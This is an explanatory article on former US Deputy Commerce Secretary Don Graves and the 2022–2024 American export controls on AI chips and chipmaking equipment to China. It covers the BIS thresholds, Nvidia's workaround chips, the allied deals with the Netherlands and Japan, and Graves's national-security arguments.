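# Don Graves on US export controls for AI chips and chipmaking tools to China

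## Graves's role at Commerce and his views before the October 2022 rules

The United States restricts sales to China of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, introduced these restrictions in October 2022 and has revised them several times. Don Graves was deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official, from May 2021 to January 2025. Other officials announced most of the rules, while Graves spoke for the policy to companies and allied governments. He had set out much of his thinking before the first rule appeared.

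Graves came to Commerce from economic development and banking. Under President Obama he oversaw small-business and housing programmes at the Treasury, directed the President's Council on Jobs and Competitiveness, and advised Vice President Biden on domestic and economic policy. He later headed corporate responsibility at KeyBank and was a counselor to Biden during the 2020 campaign. His official biography in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Don Graves Sworn-in As Deputy Secretary of Commerce* lists no earlier work on export controls. The Senate confirmed him 89 to 7, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) backed him, citing his long dealings with business.

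Graves's opening statement at his March 2021 confirmation hearing mentioned neither China nor export controls, but senators raised both in written questions afterwards. In his answers, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations Hearing of Mr. Don Graves* (2021), he described technology as "a central domain" of strategic competition with China. He believed China aimed to "undercut America's longstanding technological advantage" and replace the United States as leader in the industries of the future, and he called the consequences of letting that happen "simply unacceptable". He also called equipment from "untrusted vendors like Huawei", the Chinese telecoms company, a threat to the security of the United States and its allies. He was more cautious when asked whether the drone maker DJI should stay under restriction, replying that he had no reason to think otherwise and looked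 forward to a briefing.

### Who held the power over export controls

Legal authority over export controls belonged to the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo. A department order of April 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *DOO 10-16* (2022), delegated nearly all of it to Alan Estevez, the under secretary who headed BIS, but the secretary kept the right to give policy direction. Thea Kendler, who became assistant secretary for export administration in December 2021, ranked below Estevez. Her offices drafted the regulations and handled licence applications.

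A deputy secretary has no comparable power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *DOO 5-1* (2011), the order that defines the post, expressly delegates only a seat on each of two loan-guarantee boards, one for steel and one for oil and gas. Otherwise the deputy is the secretary's principal deputy in all matters and does what the secretary assigns. Graves described the job to the Senate as that of a chief operating officer. His influence on export controls therefore depended on what Raimondo asked him to do. She had reason to ask a lot of him in 2022, because Estevez had been in office for only about three months by July and so had arrived after the department imposed its first controls on Russia.

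### From listed item to licence decision

An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how may go to a given country, user or use. The seller first checks whether the product is on the Commerce Control List, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on where it is going. Other controls depend on the buyer or the purpose, whether or not the product is listed. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US items only under licence. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also control goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

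If the seller needs a licence, it applies to BIS, whose staff examine the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence on them. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application. Each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*. When the agencies disagree, an interagency Operating Committee decides. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that poor information-sharing and limited consultation weakened these reviews. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) noted that BIS had only nine export control officers overseas to enforce the rules.

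The outcome of an export license application depends heavily on the review policy that officials apply. In March 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the regulations presumed denial for items under national-security controls that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to China's military. Other applications could be approved or denied. BIS can change the review policy without changing the list of controlled items, as it did in January 2026, when it moved some advanced AI chips for China from a policy of denial to case-by-case review.

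Before October 2022, the list had large gaps related to AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the list covered some lithography and deposition tools but no etching tools, and that it omitted graphics processors, the chips developers use to train most AI systems. Most decisions on Chinese applications for listed items were approvals.

Governments restrict exports of these chips partly because the chips are used in weapons as well as AI, and partly because so few companies can make them. A supply chain step controlled by a handful of suppliers is a choke point, because a government that can persuade those suppliers, or their governments, to refuse a customer leaves that customer with no other supplier. A few American firms design most of the leading AI processors, and very few factories can manufacture them. Those factories depend on lithography machines, which use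 light to print circuit patterns on silicon.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use the shortest wavelength and print the most advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and it charged about 160 million euros apiece in 2022. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are a generation older and print most of the chips in cars, phones and computers. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, place a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. A factory can use them to make chips well beyond ordinary ones by exposing the same layer several times. ASML sold 81 immersion systems of the main type in 2021 and Nikon of Japan sold four, according to figures in Bloomberg's *US Wants Dutch Supplier to Stop Selling Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022). That gave ASML about 95% of the market.

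### The visit to ASML

Graves travelled to the Netherlands and Belgium from 31 May to 3 June 2022. He toured ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven and appeared with its chief executive, Peter Wennink, to announce a $200 million expansion of the company's plant in Connecticut. In his published remarks, he called ASML "a valued member" of a group of companies choosing to invest in American chipmaking. The next day, in Brussels, he met the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher. The U.S. Department of Commerce's account of the trip, *Deputy Secretary Graves Emphasizes Priorities for Enhanced U.S.-EU Transatlantic Trade* (2022), lists semiconductor production, supply chains and the export controls on Russia among the subjects of his meetings, but does not mention China or DUV machines.

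A month later, on 5 July, Bloomberg gave a different account, reporting that American officials were lobbying the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling DUV machines to China, above all the immersion type. ASML already could not ship EUV machines there, because the Dutch government, under pressure from the Trump administration, had not granted an export licence. Bloomberg's sources, who asked for anonymity because the talks were private, said that the issue "arose" during Graves's visit. That wording does not make clear who raised it, or whether it came up with Wennink, ministers or both. The Commerce Department and the Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment. No public statement by Graves from those weeks confirms the request, so the report is evidence about American policy but only weak evidence about what he himself argued.

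The Dutch had reasons to resist. China was their third-largest trading partner, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte had said in June that he opposed reconsidering trade relations with it. Wennink objected that DUV was already a mature technology. ASML's spokeswoman said the discussion was not new and nobody had made a decision. Factories in China accounted for 14.7% of ASML's revenue in 2021, but foreign companies ran some of them, so Chinese chipmakers' own share was smaller. ASML's shares fell by as much as 8.3% in New York after the report, and Nikon's fell by up to 8.6% in Tokyo, according to the South China Morning Post's *US pushes Netherlands to ban Dutch tech supplier ASML*.

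### The "hammer"

In late July 2022, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Graves gave his fullest public account of export controls before the October rules. He opened by citing the ASML visit as an example of foreign investment in American factories, and did not mention the reported DUV request. In CSIS's transcript, *Partnership for Prosperity*, he discusses export controls almost entirely in connection with Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February.

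Graves began by criticizing the existing system of four international arrangements that coordinate export controls. One of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Russia belonged to three of the four. Wassenaar works by consensus, so one member can block a new control, and Graves said that countries without shared values could hold such tools "hostage". He wanted new structures, formal or "virtual", among countries that did share values. His example was the coalition against Russia, which had 37 partners and followed months of calls and intelligence-sharing that began in late 2021. He said the United States could not have done it alone because 40% of Russia's imports came from Europe.

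Graves called export controls "the hammer" within such a coalition, but said governments that used them also had to make things easier for their partners. He said Washington had designed its controls on Russia to have the greatest effect there and the least on American and allied economies. When his host, James Lewis, asked whether Ukraine set a precedent for controlling technology transfer, Graves called it "a very good example" of how like-minded countries could "stick it to" states that used military action, intimidation or economic coercion.

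Graves took a different tone on China. When Lewis said that some American companies had told him they drew 50 to 60% of their revenue from China, Graves agreed that it was a huge market and expected it to remain "a commercial partner of U.S. businesses". The choke points he spoke of were weak places in American and allied supply chains that another pandemic or war might expose. He did not propose using China's own weak places against it. He spoke more sharply about Huawei, which he described as a danger to American systems, and about industrial policy. He said China had spent $150 billion on chips in a few years, while the United States made 12% of the world's chips and none of the most advanced.

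Kendler had been blunter at her own nomination hearing in 2021, saying that she "wouldn't hesitate to impose unilateral controls, if necessary", according to the trade outlet Air Freight News. Graves did not rule out unilateral controls at CSIS, but his whole argument there relied on acting with other countries.

### Russia as a model for China

As evidence that export controls on Russia were working, Graves said its semiconductor imports had fallen by 74% "since we took action", but he gave no source or period of comparison. A few weeks earlier, at BIS's annual conference, officials had cited a 90% fall in shipments of critical chips to Russia from the year before, according to JD Supra's *BIS 2022 Annual Update Conference*. Almost eight months into the war, in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*, Graves put the drop in chip imports at nearly 70% from the same period a year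 earlier. These figures may measure different things, so the smaller declines cited later do not prove that imports were recovering. All three are trade statistics, which can miss goods that arrive by indirect routes. Graves knew of this problem. His talks in Brussels had covered "diversion networks", and at CSIS he warned of back doors through partner countries with weaker tools.

He also said that Russia's economy "could shrink by up to 15 percent" in 2022 and that its imports could fall by up to 40%. These figures are weaker evidence because they were the upper ends of forecasts and reflected all the sanctions on Russia, including financial ones.

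Even if every number is accurate, the controls on Russia are a limited precedent for controls on China. A BIS official who credited Raimondo and Graves with helping to build the coalition against Russia also said that it had taken "a horrific invasion" to bring the countries together. China had done nothing comparable in 2022, and a control on AI chips would be a precaution against what it might do later. Some members of Congress favored acting early. According to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Talks China Export Controls, CHIPS Act*, they asked at a committee hearing with Estevez on 19 July why Washington should wait for an attack on Taiwan before restricting chips. Graves's examples at CSIS all concerned punishing or deterring aggression, and they do not fully answer that question.

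The cost to allies is the harder difficulty. Graves's condition was that controls should hurt allies as little as possible, and a ban on sales to a customer as large as China would not meet it for ASML, or perhaps for the Netherlands. The law was also an obstacle. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) found that allied governments often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, although most can impose some controls on advanced chips. China, unlike Russia, was also spending heavily on a domestic chip industry. Each foreign product China loses gives its companies a stronger reason to buy or build a domestic one, a process known as indigenization.

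For lithography, though, the comparison with Russia partly favours the controls. Russia could buy ordinary chips from dozens of countries, and chips are small and easy to smuggle. Only two companies made immersion lithography machines, which are far harder to smuggle. Alex Capri of the Hinrich Foundation told Bloomberg that China's share of the world market for chip equipment was "negligible". Johnson Wang, an analyst in Taiwan, thought China's chip industry could stop progressing without foreign DUV machines. A coalition to deny China these machines needed the Netherlands and Japan far more than the other partners in the Russia effort. Washington reached a deal with those two governments in January 2023, after BIS had already issued its own rules.

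## The 2022 and 2023 chip rules and Graves's assurances to industry and allies

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan had yet agreed to match them. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), quotes Estevez, Kendler and the head of export enforcement, Matthew Axelrod, but not Graves. No comment by Graves on the rule from that autumn has been found. In 2023, he spoke to the companies and allied governments that the rule had unsettled.

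### What BIS restricted in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule on military and human rights grounds. In the rule's text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Kendler (2022) described a wider aim in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*. The United States had previously tried to stay a certain distance ahead of its competitors in technologies such as advanced chips, but would now seek "as large of a lead as possible".

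Under the rule, an AI chip needed a licence for China only if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power that BIS later named total processing performance. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. BIS would presume denial for most applications.

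The limits on factories depended on what a factory made. They applied to plants in China producing any of these:

- logic chips, which do the processing, with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

Suppliers needed a licence for any item subject to US export rules, including parts on no control list, if they knew it would help make such chips. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for plants owned by American or allied companies. It also added certain advanced tools made only in the United States to its control list, and restricted the parts Chinese companies would need to build their own tools.

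The rules barred "US persons" from supplying or servicing equipment for an advanced Chinese factory without a licence, even if the equipment itself fell outside US rules. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone inside the United States. Earlier controls of this kind generally applied only when a person knew that the work would support a weapons programme. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made that too hard to know. Three weeks later, a reporter asked Estevez how many people had left their jobs because of the restriction, according to the think tank CNAS's transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Estevez had no figure, but said he wanted to reach the people making decisions and working on production lines, not "the billing clerk".

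BIS extended the controls to foreign-made goods through new foreign direct product rules. Estevez gave the example of a chip designed in China and made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC's factories use American technology, so the company could not make a restricted chip and sell it to the Chinese designer without a licence. BIS applied a broader version of the rules to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, many of them involved in supercomputing.

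### How Nvidia designed around the chip test

Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just over the limit. The A100's connection to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the other limit, so the chip needed a licence.

Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. The chip had the same computing power but a slower connection, at 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The 2022 rule restricted only chips that met both its computing-power and connection-speed thresholds, so the A800 needed no licence. Connection speed matters most when many chips train one model together, because they must keep exchanging results. Even so, BIS concluded a year later that chips just below its thresholds could train AI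 models nearly as well as restricted ones.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test. Its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), required a full licence for data-centre chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

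BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04. Half an A100 would have a total performance of only 2,496, well under the 4,800 limit, but it would still need a licence because its density would still be 6.04. The density test also left older chips unrestricted. CSET explained that a lower performance limit alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips that BIS did not want to control.

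BIS created a second tier below these limits. It covered data-centre chips with a density below 5.92 that either scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A company that wanted to sell one of these to China had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a full licence. The most powerful gaming chips went through the same process.

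The A800 now needed a licence because of its computing power alone. Nvidia responded with the H20, a version of its newer H100 with fewer working cores. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just below the second tier's first limit of 2,400. Dividing that score by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.91, below the 3.2 in the tier's other test. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification under the chip rule.

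| Chip | Connection speed (GB/s) | Total processing performance | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.04 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.91 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 has less than half the A100's computing power, so the 2023 rule forced a large reduction. But its connection speed is higher than the A100's, since BIS no longer tested for that, and neither rule limited how quickly a chip could read its own memory. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference (running a model after training), and the Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as optimized for that use. BIS had written its thresholds mainly with training in mind. Sales of the H20 to China later led to a separate dispute.

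### What else changed in October 2023

BIS also tried to close routes around the controls after learning that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the chip controls beyond China and Macau to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. CSET expected BIS to deny an H100 sale to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but to approve one to a French company's subsidiary there. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from cloud providers based elsewhere.

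Under a new requirement, chip manufacturers had to investigate further if a customer's design would go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and added 13 Chinese entities to the Entity List.

Raimondo told reporters that the "vast majority of semiconductors will remain unrestricted", according to *Biden's chip war against China is ramping up with new restrictions on advanced chips* (Boak, 2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing Items* (2023), quotes her, Estevez and Kendler. Neither document quotes Graves. No remark by him on the October 2023 update has turned up, and his known statements from 2023 all came before it, though he may have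 discussed it elsewhere.

### American companies and the complaint about acting alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and summarised them in the 2023 text, mostly without naming the commenters. One commenter warned that the rule was so complex that few people could understand it, and that cautious companies would refuse lawful sales. Some wanted BIS to consult industry more before it acted. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take the business that Americans lost.

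BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees. It rejected a long delay before such rules take effect, because six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. But it said it shared the concern that unilateral controls put American companies at a disadvantage.

Estevez said in October 2022 that American toolmakers wanted the same restrictions on their foreign competitors. He described the American rule as a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would bear some of the cost itself. The roughly 11 types of tool on the new list had no foreign competition yet, he said, but companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could develop equivalents in time. He expected an agreement with their governments before that happened. A Bloomberg reporter pointed out that Lam Research, an American toolmaker, was already predicting a significant fall in its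 Chinese sales, and asked why allies would accept similar losses without compensation. Estevez answered that China's military development threatened them too.

Trade figures partly support the complaint about lost sales. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.4 billion in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the rule was in force for less than three months of 2022, so it cannot have caused most of that year's fall. The figures also leave out sales that American companies made to China through other countries.

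Graves addressed the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, on 31 January 2023, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Commerce Official Calls for Partnerships with Global Allies in Tech Race with China* (2023). In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves at the Information Technology Industry Council*, he accused China of trying to obtain American dual-use technology for its military and said BIS's controls kept American products from "bad actors". But his prepared text does not mention the October 2022 chip rule. His example of successful export controls was again Russia, which he said was taking chips from dishwashers and breast pumps to repair military equipment.

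In the speech, Graves offered the industry other kinds of help. He promoted the $50 billion Congress had given his department for American chipmaking and asked companies to join public-private partnerships. He also said the United States could not lead in technology without working closely with allies. He did not discuss the revenue companies were losing in China.

### The deal with Japan and the Netherlands

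By then Washington had obtained much of what the toolmakers wanted. On 27 January, Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to apply some of the American restrictions to their own companies, including ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. They did not plan to announce the agreement. When asked that day whether the talks had covered semiconductors, President Biden said much of the discussion was private.

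Graves went a little further on 31 January, when he told Reuters at an event in Washington that he could not discuss the deal yet, but suggested asking "our friends in Japan and the Netherlands". This confirmed that a deal existed but revealed none of its terms. Alper and Shepardson (2023), in *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China*, called it the most direct American acknowledgement so far. They did not name the event, though Graves spoke to the trade association on the same day. The Commerce Department added by email that multilateral controls work better than unilateral ones, repeating a sentence from Kendler's October briefing almost word for word.

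The two allies had reasons to keep quiet. They were restricting sales to a major customer, and the Dutch had resisted American pressure over ASML's DUV machines the previous summer. ASML's *Announcement* (2023) stressed that governments still had to turn the agreement into law, and that most of the company's business in China involved older types of chip. Estevez thought some allied governments preferred to let the United States be "the bad guy". He also offered them an incentive to adopt similar controls, since BIS would then not need to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies.

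CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* called the US decision to act first a "major diplomatic gamble", because Dutch and Japanese suppliers could have replaced American ones in China. The deal largely removed that risk for the most advanced equipment.

In July 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch followed in September with controls on ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines. Neither government named China in its rule. Their restrictions did not exactly match the American ones. In October 2023, BIS extended US licensing to some older ASML immersion machines that the Dutch had left unrestricted, if they were bound for advanced Chinese factories.

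Graves visited Japan that September, about two months after Japan's new equipment controls took effect. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves at Temple University Japan* (Graves, 2023), he described "a high-stakes, must-win technology competition between democracies and authoritarian adversaries". He assured his audience that American investment in domestic industry did not mean "going it alone", and promised closer cooperation with Japan and South Korea on enforcing technology controls. He did not mention Japan's equipment controls or the American chip controls. As in January, he used Russia as an example of what export control partnerships could do.

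### Samsung, SK hynix and their factories in China

Of South Korea's two large memory makers, Samsung made about 40% of its NAND flash in the Chinese city of Xi'an, and SK hynix made about half of its DRAM in Wuxi, according to The Korea Times' *US to ensure Korean chipmakers' smooth operation regarding China curbs*. Both companies' Chinese factories relied partly on American equipment and would gradually fall behind if it could not be replaced or upgraded. In October 2022 Washington gave the companies a one-year waiver from the equipment restrictions, and by September 2023 it had a month left.

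Graves arrived in Seoul on 21 September and told the Yonhap news agency that the United States would "do everything that we can" to let companies continue their business. He said the US government wanted to allow legitimate business and did not want to "constrain" companies "unnecessarily". He also argued that successful companies could pay for the research that would keep the United States and its partners ahead.

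The promise was narrower than it sounded, because it left the decision on waivers with the US government. Graves said that companies were getting "the opportunity to explain to us why they should receive a waiver", and would not comment on individual cases.

Graves's emphasis also differed from that of Estevez, who had said a year earlier that "we do not balance trade with national security". The two positions are easier to reconcile because the rule treated allied companies' factories in China more leniently than Chinese-owned ones from the start. But American toolmakers could have made the same argument about research, since they too paid for it partly with Chinese sales and the rule cut off some of their Chinese customers.

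Within weeks, in October 2023, the United States gave the Korean companies what they wanted by replacing the one-year waiver with an open-ended authorization under its validated end-user programme. The programme lets approved factories receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The arrangement ended not long after Graves left office. In September 2025, under President Trump, BIS removed the factories from the programme with effect from 31 December, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not to let them expand or upgrade their technology. At the end of December 2025, the United States reportedly approved equipment shipments to both companies' Chinese factories for 2026 under one-year licences.

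## Graves's national-security case in 2024 and the December 2024 rules

Through 2023, Graves discussed export controls mainly in relation to Russia and said little about why the United States should deny technology to China. He gave more of the reasoning in 2024. He spoke to a business group in January, to exporters at BIS's annual conference in March and to the think tank CSIS in September. In December, the Commerce Department published a national security strategy with a foreword by him.

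Together, these make an argument in four steps:

1. Advanced chips and AI have military uses as well as commercial ones.
2. China intends to use them to modernise its armed forces, and has growing power to do so.
3. A lead in such technologies reinforces itself.
4. The United States should therefore advance faster and also slow China down.

Graves did not make the whole argument in any one speech. The claim that leads reinforce themselves comes from the body of the strategy, which the department wrote.

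### Why commercial chips became a military matter

Governments once did most of the research behind military technology. In a December 2024 fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Commerce argued that private companies now lead and that armed forces adapt what those companies develop. Commercial technology can therefore also "tip the balance of power in war". If that is right, banning weapons sales is not enough, because the same chips can train an AI model for a hospital or for a missile designer.

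Graves made the national-security case cautiously on 9 January 2024, when he spoke to the National Foreign Trade Council, a business association. He said export controls were meant to stop anyone diverting American innovation "to destructive ends" while leaving room for innovation at home. On this account, the danger in selling a chip is that the wrong user ends up with it. He also reminded the companies that many of them already advised BIS through its technical committees.

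The dual-use argument alone does not explain why Washington restricted the newest chips. The department wrote in its fact sheet that older, simpler "foundational" chips power tanks and missiles, yet American rules left most of those unrestricted. The case for restricting the newest chips depends on AI and on weapons China might build later. BIS reasoned that more capable AI models could help in developing cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, GovConExec reported in December 2024. China's current arsenal offers little evidence for or against that forecast.

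### China's intentions and power

In March, in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves at the BIS Update*, Graves called China the only state with "both the intent and increasingly, the power" to reshape the international order. He warned that adversaries could use critical technologies to modernise their militaries, and said China would do "everything in its power to out-innovate us" and to get around American rules. He also acknowledged that the two countries' economies relied on each other and that both had an interest in dealing with climate change.

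A country can want to change the international order without planning to use force, and Graves gave his audience no evidence that connected the two. The department offered somewhat more in its December strategy, which cited China's policy of merging civilian and military research and its military "provocations" in the East and South China Seas and the Taiwan Strait. This supports the claim that China is building up its forces, but doesn't show how far the build-up depends on American chips. Graves may have known more than he could say in public, since he led a group of officials from across the department who regularly received intelligence briefings on emerging technologies.

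In the March speech, Graves also gave export controls a broader aim than he had in January. He said the job "will never be done" because technology keeps changing, and that success would depend on constant revision and on "the strategic impeding and disrupting of adversary advancement" when national security required it. Impeding advancement targets China's progress itself, while a rule against diversion leaves China free to advance by its own efforts as long as American goods do not reach its military.

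### Why a lead might reinforce itself

*The Decisive Decade*, the U.S. Department of Commerce's strategy of 16 December, gave the reason for going that far. It argued that chips, AI and similar technologies are "foundational", meaning that much of the rest of the economy and the military builds on them. A country that leads in them gains an immediate advantage, which it can use to develop the next generation sooner. The department called this a "flywheel effect". The same effect makes early losses more damaging, because a rival that moves ahead can also compound its gains.

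This step supplies a reason to act before China attacks anyone, which Graves's comparison with Russia in 2022 had not done. It also fits the goal of the largest possible lead, because if advantages compound, a fixed lead of a few years is a poor target. Kendler had described that goal in 2022, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, had declared it that September, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

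But the department's own account of American industry counts against a strong version of the claim. The United States invented solar panels and once led in making chips, but lost its position in both industries. The department blamed foreign subsidies, weak domestic investment and the loss of "learning by doing", the skill that manufacturers gain from production itself. So a lead can erode when production moves elsewhere. Learning by doing is also a problem for export controls, because a Chinese chipmaker that gains customers when the controls remove American goods from the market will get more practice.

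### Choke points and "balance"

At CSIS on 23 September, Graves said the United States was "perhaps five or 10 years ahead" of its closest competitors, including China, in quantum technology and wanted to keep that lead, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Seeking to Strike 'Balance' With Quantum Export Controls, Official Says*. He said his department had learned from its recent controls and now understood where choke points would let it keep the most important technologies away from adversaries. He was now describing choke points as something the United States could use against others, whereas in 2022, also at CSIS, he had spoken of them as weaknesses in American and allied supply chains.

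But Graves said the administration did not want to stop the whole world from developing technology, and hoped to "pick and choose" controls that would have the most effect and match those of its trading partners. He said the government would not compromise on national security, "full stop", but had to recognise that "economic security is also national security". He wanted to get "that balance just right", Export Compliance Daily reported.

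Estevez had said in 2022 that his bureau did not balance trade against national security. Graves could agree in principle and still weigh lost sales, because he counted a strong American industry as part of national security. But almost any commercial loss is then a harm to security, and Graves gave no test for deciding when a company's lost revenue should outweigh the security gain from denying China a product. His examples concerned quantum computing, where sales to China were far smaller than for chips.

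### What the department conceded in its strategy

Graves had told the trade council in January that the strategy would appear "in the coming weeks". It came out eleven months later, five weeks before the Trump administration took office. His foreword mentions an "expanded export control regime" but not China. The main discussion of export controls is in the body, in a passage on keeping critical technologies from adversaries. Several sentences elsewhere in the body closely follow his March speech, including the one on China's intent and power, so he was probably closely involved in the drafting, though his staff may have written both texts.

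The department argued that innovation at home helps the United States "run faster", and that it is "equally important" to "slow down" adversaries who would use American technology to harm the country. The department then qualified the case for slowing them down in ways that Graves's speeches had not.

The paper presented export controls as a way to slow China rather than stop it. It said that delaying military modernisation and raising its cost "will often be the realistic measures of success". Adversaries would look for substitutes, evade the rules and build up their own industries, so BIS would have to keep adapting. This makes the policy easier to defend when China still makes progress, but also harder to test, because knowing whether a control caused a two-year delay requires an estimate of what China would have achieved without it. The department admitted a similar difficulty about deterrence,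 which it called "hard to observe" because success means that nothing happens.

The department also accepted much of what American companies had been saying since 2022. It wrote in *The Decisive Decade* that when an adversary has alternatives, some unilateral controls may impose costs on American industry "without any appreciable national security benefit". The department still reserved the right to act alone when the stakes were high enough.

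In its most surprising concession, the department suggested that keeping China supplied with less advanced American technology could "in some cases undercut adversary attempts to indigenize". When Chinese companies buy American products, their domestic suppliers lose revenue and the chance to improve through use. The drawback is that the Chinese buyer gets a working product immediately. The department did not say how old a technology must be before the benefit outweighs this drawback, which became a central question when Washington later reconsidered chip sales to China.

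Graves's public remarks only partly match these concessions. His statement that the job would never be done is consistent with aiming for delay, and his concern for economic security fits the warning about unilateral controls. But his insistence that the United States "must prevent" technology transfer to an adversary sets a standard the strategy is not expected to meet. Neither his two prepared speeches that year nor the report of his September talk contains the argument about indigenization. The department's fact sheet makes an even stronger claim, that the chip controls were "directly impacting" China's ability to improve weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, but gives no evidence of the effect.

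### Raimondo on running faster

In an interview with The Wall Street Journal the same month, Raimondo argued that export controls mattered far less than investment in the contest with China over chips, according to *The only way to beat China is to stay ahead of them*. "We have to run faster, out innovate them," she said.

That differed in tone from her remarks a year earlier, when she said the United States led the world in AI and would not let China catch up. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* treats those earlier remarks as a clear outline of American strategy. Her later remarks were also in some tension with her department's latest chip rules, which she had presented only weeks before as a way to impair China's abilities, according to ICAS's *Trade ‘n Tech Dispatch* (2024).

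Her positions are compatible if controls only gain time and how well the United States uses that time depends on investment. That reading is close to the strategy's modest measure of success but fits less well with its claim that slowing adversaries is "equally important". Graves, who had called in September for "both an offense and a defensive strategy", did not rank the two.

### The rules of 2 December 2024

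The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had released those rules two weeks before the strategy. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS said they were meant to "further impair" China's capacity to make advanced chips for weapons, AI and other computing with military uses. The new rules dealt with the memory that processors need and with the companies and machines that could help China replace foreign suppliers, whereas the earlier rules had dealt mainly with processors and factories.

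High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside a processor to feed it data quickly. An AI processor wastes much of its computing power if data arrives too slowly. The earlier thresholds applied only to processors, so a Chinese company could design its own AI chip and buy the memory abroad. Nearly all of that memory came from SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron, which made it a choke point of the kind Graves had described in September. BIS now required a licence to sell the advanced stacks to anyone in China. The control applied to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still sell its H20 processor with the memory built in.

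BIS also put new restrictions on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool, according to Kharon's *US Imposes New Export Controls on China's Semiconductor Industry*. To do so, it added eight entries to the Commerce Control List and revised eight existing ones, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

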